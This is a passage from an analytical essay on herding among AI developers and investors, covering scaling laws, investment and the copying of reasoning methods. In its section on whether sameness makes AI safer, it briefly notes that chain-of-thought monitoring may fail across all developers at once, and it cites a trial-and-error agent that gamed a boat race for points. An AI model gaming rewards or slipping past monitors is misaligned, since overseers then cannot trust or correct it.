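| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, which makes it much cheaper to run, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Chinchilla also beat MT-NLG on three of four common-sense tests, although training MT-NLG took nearly 50% more compute by the 6 × N × D formula.

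The comparison with Gopher was imperfect because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm and the way it split text into tokens. But Chinchilla did better on nearly every kind of test, as DeepMind had predicted from the 400 smaller runs.

The other developers may have imitated one another, or they may all have relied on the same published result. Hoffmann and colleagues mention both Kaplan's scaling laws and the example of GPT-3. A rough calculation helps to separate the two explanations. Under Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws, the number of training tokens should grow in proportion to about N^0.37, where N is the number of parameters. Starting from GPT-3, that gives about 360 billion tokens for Gopher and 450 billion for MT-NLG. Their developers used fewer, 300 billion and 270 billion respectively.

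So the formula alone does not explain why the number of tokens stayed so close to GPT-3's. Developers may have treated OpenAI's choice as a sensible default, which would be a mild form of herding. They may also have wanted a fair comparison with GPT-3, or not had enough good text to train on more tokens.

An information cascade would also require developers to have had evidence against the rule and set it aside. Nothing in Hoffmann and colleagues' account suggests this. DeepMind itself trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens before it published a better rule. It seems more likely that most developers had no test results of their own to ignore. Testing the rule took hundreds of training runs, and rivals would benefit too if the tester published the results.

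DeepMind published its result less than two years after GPT-3 appeared, and other teams could check it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that several confirmed the main finding, though one found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on data quality. Developers did not all settle on 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company with many users also has to pay to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers deliberately train some small models far beyond that ratio to make them cheaper to use.

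The shared error wasted a lot of compute, but it was easy to correct because DeepMind had a reason to test it and was willing to publish the result. If DeepMind had kept the result secret, its rivals might have kept building oversized models for longer.

### Sutskever's complaint

Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and that "everyone started to do the same thing". He said this had left the world with more companies than ideas. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and doubted that making models another hundred times larger would transform what they can do.

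He had a financial interest in arguing that new ideas mattered more than having the most compute. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach and had much less money than its largest rivals. He also declined to describe his ideas in detail, so outsiders could not compare them with the standard method.

Other evidence suggested that the standard method was in trouble. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described press reports that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the claim about Anthropic, writing that the company's large model had performed well but was more useful for improving a smaller one.

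Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 support the idea of a slowdown. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

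In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Once the loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in small part to AI automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this reading, the company fixed the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may come from the way OpenAI measured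 it. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

These figures count against the idea that pretraining had little room left to improve. They fit Sutskever's emphasis on research better, since new ideas seem to have contributed to the gains, but those ideas improved the common method instead of replacing it. The success of pretraining also does not show how good the neglected alternatives would have been, just as the group that never tries option b cannot learn how good it is.

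Investors have begun to fund some of those alternatives. World Labs and AMI Labs, which build "world models" that predict how a scene or situation will change, each raised at least $1 billion in 2026. Other companies may imitate them, as happened with the earlier method. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

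### Whether sameness makes AI safer

Some people who worry about AI risk are glad that developers use the same approach. Suppose each distinct approach has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. If four developers share one approach, the chance of disaster is 10%. If they use four different approaches, all four must be safe to avoid a disaster, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

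Using the same method also makes safety research more widely useful, because people who study the inner workings of transformers can apply what they learn to nearly every leading model. It makes models easier to compare, too. Microsoft could report the loss of its own base model on OpenAI's test data because both companies pretrain in the same way and split text into the same tokens.

The 10% figure is too low even on the argument's own terms. Developers that share a method still differ in their data, security and safeguards, so one may have an accident that the others avoid. If each of four developers still has a 10% risk of an accident, the risk that at least one of them has an accident is between 10% and 34%.

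The calculation also treats all disasters as equally bad. When several approaches are in use, people who discover a serious defect in one can switch to another, which Klinger and colleagues call resilience. If every developer uses the same approach, they all have the defect at once and may have nothing to switch to.

Shared safety methods create a similar blind spot. Developers commonly try to catch misbehaviour by monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI expects today's main methods of auditing models to become less reliable as pretraining improves. If every developer depends on the same kind of monitoring, they could all start missing a problem at about the same time.

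A deeper problem is that the argument assumes the risk of each approach is fixed and known. Suppose instead that each approach is equally likely to carry a 2% or an 18% risk, which still averages 10%. An industry that commits to one at random faces a 10% risk. If it could test four on a small scale and deploy only the safest, the average risk would fall to 3%, because all four would carry the 18% risk only one time in sixteen.

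Variety in research can therefore reduce risk even if variety in deployment increases it. But this works only if small-scale tests reveal the danger and companies then choose the safer method. Developers adopted the transformer because it was accurate and quick to train, and scaling because it gave predictable returns.

Developers may have been lucky in the method they settled on. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that language models might be safer than the alternatives. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and seem to pick up roughly normal human values from it, which developers can then adjust. Systems that learn purely by trial and error have no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, a system trained this way learned to drive in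 circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

If Marblestone is right, some of the new money for alternatives could make AI more dangerous. In April 2026 David Silver, who had led DeepMind's research on learning by trial and error, raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that aims to build superintelligence without imitating human data.

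## The rush of developers and investors after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

By late 2022 the leading developers were building language models in much the same way, so several of them could have released a chatbot. OpenAI released one first, partly because of competition from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters account, when OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told staff to speed up a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November.

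Altman had heard what Anthropic was building, but Anthropic had not launched it, so he had no results to learn from. His haste makes most sense if he expected to gain by being first, which fits a contest better than an information cascade.

### How the large companies reacted

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could have rivalled ChatGPT. In December 2022, the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz wrote that Google might be reluctant to use LaMDA because advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an advert. Chatbots also mixed fiction with fact and could produce hate speech, which might damage Google's brand.

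ChatGPT's success removed none of these drawbacks, but it gave Google new evidence that the public wanted such a product and a stronger reason not to wait, since a competitor would supply it. Google's management declared a "code red". Either the evidence or the competition could have changed Google's plans without any herding.

Within weeks, ChatGPT's launch had changed what safety staff at Google were doing. Grant and Metz reported that Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. They gave no numbers, and some of those staff may have worked on making the new products safer.

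Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot called Bard, which used LaMDA. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) presented Bard as part of a reorientation around AI that Google had begun six years earlier. This describes Google's research fairly but doesn't explain why the company announced Bard when it did.

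Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, before the rush. In January 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a further "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment". Thurrott's *Microsoft Officially Extends Partnership With OpenAI* noted that Microsoft did not confirm the $10 billion reported by the news site Semafor. Google and Amazon then invested in Anthropic. The sums in the table come from The Verge and from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator.

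| Date | Company | Move |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft | Extended its OpenAI partnership; its total investment reached $13.75 billion by October 2024 |
| February 2023 | Google | Announced Bard and invested $300 million in Anthropic for about 10% of the company |
| February 2023 | Meta | Set up a central product group for generative AI |
| July 2023 | xAI | Elon Musk announced the company |
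| September 2023 | Amazon | Announced a $4 billion investment in Anthropic |
| October 2023 | Google | Agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in Anthropic |
| November 2024 | Amazon | Announced another $4 billion for Anthropic |

Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and announced his own AI company four months later. These positions are compatible in a race, because a competitor can want everyone to pause but keep going if the others don't stop.

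Google and Amazon were developing their own models while they funded Anthropic. The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes such stakes as a hedge against the failure of a company's own AI work and a way to counter competitors' deals. Hedging would make sense even if no competitor had made a deal, while countering deals is part of competing with other companies.

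By December 2025 OpenAI was the one under pressure, and Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini models. Goldman (2025) reported that in his memo Altman promised a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

### The reasons leaders gave for spending

In July 2024 the Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked Alphabet's executives whether the hyperscalers might have built too much by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He said that Alphabet could use any surplus infrastructure elsewhere in its business, but that not being at the front would do much more harm.

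A standard result from the theory of stock control shows how much extra building this reasoning can justify. Suppose a company loses u for each unit of capacity it lacks and o for each unit it does not need. Its expected loss is smallest if it builds the capacity K for which

P(demand ≤ K) = u/(u + o).

If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, and each unit of shortage costs the company as much as each unit of surplus, it should build 50 units. If a unit of shortage costs four times as much, it should build 80. It will then have spare capacity 80% of the time, with an average of 32 units idle, compared with 12.5 if it had built 50. Idle data centres would therefore not show that such a company had made a mistake.

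They might still be wasteful for the industry. Suppose that three-quarters of the cost of a shortage comes from customers who move to a rival that can serve them equally well. The rival gains what the company loses, so for the industry a shortage costs no more than a surplus, and 50 units would be enough. Every company would still have a good reason to build 80, so the industry would build too much.

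Pichai's fear of falling behind is therefore consistent with a contest between companies, but his point about reusing infrastructure does not depend on rivals. That point is more persuasive for Alphabet, which has search, video and cloud businesses, than for a developer that sells only AI. It is weaker if Alphabet has to rent its surplus to outsiders when other hyperscalers also have spare capacity.

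Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a similar answer that summer. Fortune (2024) reported that he would rather build capacity before Meta needed it than too late, because new infrastructure takes so long to set up. He expected Meta's next model, Llama 4, to need almost ten times as much computing power as Llama 3. Long construction times and the published scaling laws were common knowledge, so companies could have decided independently to build early.

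Zuckerberg's later comments were more about competition. Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* quotes him as saying that wasting such a sum would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was to be "out of position" if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived early. If he believes that being late would cost Meta much more than that sum, even a modest chance that superintelligence arrives early could justify the spending.

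Neither man argued that AI spending must be worthwhile because others were doing it, which is how a follower in a cascade would reason. But executives are unlikely to tell shareholders that they are copying others, so internal documents are better evidence. The FTC quotes one from an unnamed cloud company. The company worried that it might miss the chance to develop essential know-how if it waited for its own models to mature, and it expected to learn faster by working with a developer. This again sounds like a contest, combined with a real opportunity to learn.

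The partnerships also gave the cloud companies private data on their partners' finances and on how well the models performed. One company called this a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. An investor with this access has less need to guess what a partner knows from what the partner does, but unusual demand from a few partners could still mislead the investor.

The FTC found possible hoarding of scarce chips. An employee of one cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the chips, and that the discounts encouraged hoarding. A customer that expects a shortage may reserve more than it needs, partly because its rivals will take whatever is left. If cloud companies treat all these orders as lasting demand, they may build too much, as telecommunications companies did when they relied on exaggerated figures for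 internet traffic.

Alphabet's results have so far supported Pichai and counted against Sandler's worry, at least for Alphabet. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company's cloud revenue had grown by 82% in a year, with strong demand for AI infrastructure. This growth is only partly reassuring, because some of Google's cloud customers are AI developers that Google and other investors fund, an example of circular financing.

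### Investors who backed both rivals

More than 20 venture capital firms turned Anthropic down early on, according to Anjney Midha, one of its investors. Its earliest money came instead from people involved in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion from roughly 230, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Facebook had raised only $2.4 billion before it went public in 2012.

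A few companies now dominate venture funding. In May 2024 the accounting firm EY projected that venture investment in generative AI would reach $12 billion worldwide that year. OpenAI alone raised $110 billion in early 2026. Venture funding set a monthly record in February 2026, which *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026) attributed to OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless-car company Waymo. Technology companies and sovereign wealth funds also invest in these developers, so the totals do not reflect venture firms' decisions alone.

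At least 95 investors have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* put the number at about 90, or 42% of OpenAI's investors and roughly a third of Anthropic's. Not all of them chose to invest in both companies. The investment firm Iconiq backed Anthropic but gained its OpenAI stake when OpenAI bought another company in Iconiq's portfolio.

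Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors. A firm would typically take a large stake in one start-up, join its board and give it advice, so founders did not want the same firm helping a rival. When Sound Ventures wanted to invest in Anthropic in 2023, it asked the chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, for permission. By February 2026 Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was preparing to put more than $200 million into Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026).

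Diversification is a good reason for a fund to invest in two rival AI companies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that demand for AI disappoints and both companies fail. Otherwise one of them wins the whole market, and each is equally likely to do so. A fund that backs one company has a 60% chance of losing its money, while a fund that splits the same sum between them has only a 20% chance of losing everything, and its average return need not fall. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, the technology reporter Mascarenhas compares the approach to buying an index fund.

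But backing more rivals cannot reduce the remaining 20% risk, because all of them depend on demand for AI. Diversification explains how a fund divides its money among AI developers, but not why it puts such a large share of its money into AI. A fund that sells some of its OpenAI shares to invest in Anthropic is spreading its risk, while one that sells its holdings in medicine and energy to do so is concentrating it.

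The old taboo against investing in rival companies may have weakened for practical reasons. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, but few venture firms can afford a stake that large in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors with small stakes often have no board seat and may not receive confidential information, so they have fewer secrets to leak. Developers that need enormous sums also find it harder to refuse investors who back a rival. Each firm that breaks the taboo makes it safer for others to do the same, which is a form of strategic complementarity.

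Some investors seem to care about what their peers hold. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group said in a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted that few large funds want to say, "We missed both". This is consistent with reputational herding, although missing two very profitable investments would also be a financial disappointment.

Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital have refused to back Anthropic, and Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, called his firm "serial monogamists". These refusals are weak evidence against reputational herding because both firms already owned shares in OpenAI, so nobody could accuse them of missing both AI companies. Khosla Ventures has also backed several AI coding companies, which its founder says are targeting very different markets.

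Investors still use their own judgement about OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026 Newcomer's *Latest Fundraising Efforts Show OpenAI & Anthropic on Divergent Paths* found that people who had backed both companies now saw them very differently. One spoke of "infinite demand" for Anthropic's shares, while OpenAI was hoping for a comeback. This counts against a simple cascade in which later investors ignore news about each company, but investors may still be imitating one another in their enthusiasm for AI as a whole.

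### Do investors reward companies for copying?

If investors give more money to companies that follow their peers, even a sceptical manager has a reason to follow. Two papers from 2026 examine this among companies that hire people with AI skills, by measuring how closely each company matches its competitors in the AI skills it seeks or employs. Neither specifically studies frontier developers.

Godoy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Herding Toward AI*, used the skills listed in employees' profiles and found that companies that followed their peers attracted about $630,000 more in capital. This was true only of companies with "absorptive capacity", the ability to acquire and use outside knowledge.

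In *AI skill herding and capital investment*, an unrefereed draft, Masi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared employee profiles with job advertisements and found that following peers did not reliably bring in more capital on its own. They illustrate the combined effects with a company that normally raises $1 million a year in equity and is close to a centre of AI research. Following its peers is associated with raising about $630,000 more if the company has many staff trained in science and engineering, and about $510,000 less without such staff.

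These two papers are almost certainly versions of one project, so they should count as one piece of evidence. They share three of their four authors, the fourth is Pedro Godoy in one and Pedro Masi in the other, and the $630,000 figure appears in both. But Godoy and colleagues find the benefit using employee profiles, while Masi and colleagues find that matching peers' actual staff brings no extra capital and that only matching their advertised hiring does. Until the authors explain the difference, it is unclear which kind of copying investors reward, if either.

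The measure also captures companies that adopt similar technology without copying each other, which is not herding. Two companies may advertise for the same skills because both read the same research or serve the same customers. Cause and effect are also uncertain, since a company that expects to raise money may advertise jobs before the money arrives. But if investors do penalise copying by companies without technical staff, they are considering more than whether a company follows the AI trend.

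### Careers and the fear of being wrong alone

The argument about reputation in Scharfstein and Stein's model applies most easily to fund managers. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *What Does AI Say About The Hyperscalers’ Decision*, describes a manager who thinks AI shares are overpriced. If she avoids them while they rise, she falls behind her peers and may lose her bonus or her job. If she buys them and they crash, she can say that everyone made the same mistake.

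The article similarly argues that a chief executive who stopped building data centres would have to admit to wasting hundreds of billions of dollars, and would probably be fired. But this would be true even if no other company had built any. The motive is reluctance to admit an earlier mistake, whereas reputational herding depends on what peers are doing. The two motives could be told apart by looking at a newly hired chief executive. She could blame her predecessor for the existing data centres, so she should find it easy to cut spending unless she also fears standing out from her rivals.

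As evidence, the article cites answers from three chatbots, all of which predicted that executives would probably keep spending. The prompt described the executives as doubting the investment and fearing humiliation, so the answers are not evidence of whether real executives have such doubts.

Meta is a better test of whether chief executives spend heavily because they fear dismissal. Zuckerberg largely controls the company, and the article notes that he kept his position after losing about $80 billion on the metaverse, a project to build virtual worlds. If fear of dismissal were the main reason, he should be more willing than other chief executives to hold back. Instead he has defended spending in much the same terms as Pichai. One company isn't enough to settle the question, and Zuckerberg may care about his reputation for reasons other than keeping his job.

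Researchers could test whether the argument holds for fund managers by comparing them with people who invest their own money. If wealthy families with similar goals and access to the same deals put as large a share into AI as professional managers do, career concerns probably explain little. The argument would be wrong about these managers if dismissal records showed that those who lost money alongside their peers were just as likely to be fired as those who lost the same amount alone.

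If executives privately forecast a good return before they knew their rivals' budgets, that would be strong evidence against reputational herding. If they forecast a loss and approved the spending anyway, investigators would still need to find out whether the executives feared for their own careers or for the company's future.

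## How fast AI companies copy one another's methods, from 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, other companies rushed to release chatbots that several of them could already have built. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, and this time its rivals had a new training method to copy. Within seven months DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic and Google had all released reasoning models of their own.

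### Training a model to reason

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers build one from a pretrained language model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 on examples of step-by-step reasoning and with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and four reach the right answer. A program checks the answers, and the training algorithm then makes the reasoning in the four good attempts more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely. GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives each attempt the weight

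(r − m)/s,

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward for all 16 attempts and s is their standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt has a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt had been right, its weight would have been +3.9, so rare successes count for more.

Epoch AI measured the method's benefit by estimating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1's scores. It would have needed about nine times as much on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. Estimates for Anthropic's models centred on a tenfold gain but ranged from no gain to a hundredfold. About half of that gain came from letting the model think for longer, which makes each answer more expensive. About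 a tenth of the benchmarks, or standard tests, showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were larger in maths and programming, where answers are easy to check.

### The releases that followed o1

The dates below come from Epoch AI's database of models.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
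| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 194 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have been Google's first reasoning model, so 194 days is the longest that Google could have taken.

OpenAI's rivals were already working on reasoning when it launched o1 in September 2024. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) recall in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution and OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown had both pointed towards reasoning. By mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. The launch of o1 then showed that the idea worked in a product.

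Outsiders do not know when each rival began its project. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the 165 days between that announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on other work, such as larger training runs, testing and product design. But two weeks is so short that Anthropic may already have had a similar project under way.

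DeepSeek partly trained DeepSeek-V3, which it released in late December 2024, on the outputs of an early version of R1. So it must have had a working reasoning model within about 100 days of o1-preview's release, and perhaps much sooner. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the table may understate how far behind the others were.

R1 then gave everyone a second model to learn from, since anyone could download it. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that it also powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full chain of thought. But Grok 3 came out only four weeks after R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks after, so their developers had probably started work before they could study R1.

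Rivals could use o1 themselves and measure the improvement, so this sequence does not look much like an information cascade. They all wanted a reasoning model because they were responding to the same good evidence, and competition helps explain why they wanted one so soon.

### How a method spreads

A spillover is knowledge that one developer produces and others use without paying for it. Epoch AI asked whether spillovers could make up for having only a tenth of a rival's compute. Such a gap is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To narrow it, a spillover must help the poorer company much more than the richer one. If a published method doubles the efficiency of both, the gap is still tenfold.

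Papers can help others reproduce much of a method even when they leave out the details. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew the broad outline of its design came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. Their version, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. But rich companies read papers too, including those in which DeepSeek describes its inventions.

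People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French developer Mistral, but higher pay gives researchers a reason to move to the leading companies instead. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living. Staff moves may therefore help the leading companies more than the ones following them.

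A company can also infer a rival's methods from its product by studying which tasks the product does well, how long it takes and what mistakes it makes. A visible chain of thought makes this easier. Once the follower knows the method, it must still run its own training. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustration of how long this takes, and the leader keeps improving during that time.

Sometimes a follower gains just from learning that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running time that many people had thought out of reach. Suppose a research project would cost $100 million and be worth $500 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance of success expects to lose $50 million, so it does not start. If a rival's launch raises that estimate to 60%, the expected gain is $200 million. Even if sharing the market with the rival halves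 the prize, the company still expects to gain $50 million. The company changes its mind because of what its rival did, but it still weighs all the evidence it has.

Epoch AI doubts that published papers, staff moves, reverse engineering and knowing that a result is possible together come close to closing a tenfold gap. Leaders also learn from followers in these ways, and followers still spend heavily on their own experiments. Epoch AI finds some support in an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, though it concedes that market value is a poor stand-in for compute.

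### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It mostly benefits the follower, because the leader has already paid to develop the stronger model and anyone with an account can collect its answers.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work by distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, against 71.5%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek trained the smaller models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens.

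Followers may have collected far more than that from American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least ten million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these could have supplied 100 billion tokens.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. For example, if distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, the gap falls from tenfold to a little over threefold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, a model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most that sixfold saving.

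Distillation may help followers less than it appears to, for several reasons. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Copying answers doesn't replace reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to build training tasks and run them. A leader can also keep its best model for itself or for selected customers. A company that relies on distillation needs a better model to learn from, so it can catch up this way, but to take the lead it has to invent something or find more compute.

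### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

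Leads also get shorter when companies release models more often, so this may not mean that copying became seven times faster. Suppose two equally good developers take turns to release a model and never learn anything from each other. Each lead lasts six months if they each release one model a year, but only one month if they each release one every two months. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average interval between leading releases fell from 213 days in the period up to 2024 to 120 days in the early reasoning period and then to 51 days. More frequent releases could therefore account for much of the change.

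Even so, the leading companies' models score close together. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 on the index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI estimates the pace of progress since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, so the three-point gap equals about ten weeks of progress.

More people have measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

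The lag is longer in cybersecurity. The strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart place this between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April, so the lag was six to seven months. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had reported a lag of four to seven months in summer 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

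### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how long DeepSeek took to catch up with o1-preview depend heavily on the definition of catching up. Raschka puts the lag at 130 days, the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Cloutier and colleagues averaged several benchmarks of their own choice and found that R1 was still well short of o1-preview. By their measure, DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version of R1 in May 2025, after eight and a half months.

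They also concluded that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each new era of AI. But there have been only three eras, and the latest figure depends on which model they are catching up to. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but matching GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the same tests, took six months.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was another 29 days behind because no better open-weight model had come out. An average over time will therefore usually be longer than the lag on release days. Epoch AI reported an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

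Developers can also train for tests that they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates a lag of 6 to 18 months. None of these methods can account for models that leading developers have built but not released.

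The gap in ability between leading models and their followers can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Before April 2024, the leading models gained about eight points a year on Epoch's index, so a four-month lag meant a gap of less than three points. At the more recent pace of 15 points a year, the same lag means a gap of five points.

Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers have stayed a similar distance behind because their disadvantage in compute has not changed much. The lag is therefore not a direct measure of copying, since a company that learned nothing from its rivals could still trail them by a constant interval if it bought similar hardware a few months later.

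### What copying does to incentives

Most of the cost of a new model comes from finding out how to build it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion. Only 9.6% paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. A follower that knew exactly what worked could in principle avoid most of that other spending.

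If followers skip exploratory work, final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending. Two Chinese developers disclosed enough to check this when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

Denain and Wu think these figures are largely inconclusive. The figures cover only three companies, with a wide margin of error for each. MiniMax fits the prediction partly because of one expensive family of video models. Without those models, its share falls to 12.2%, though this is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research on them. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, even though Z.ai was well behind OpenAI.

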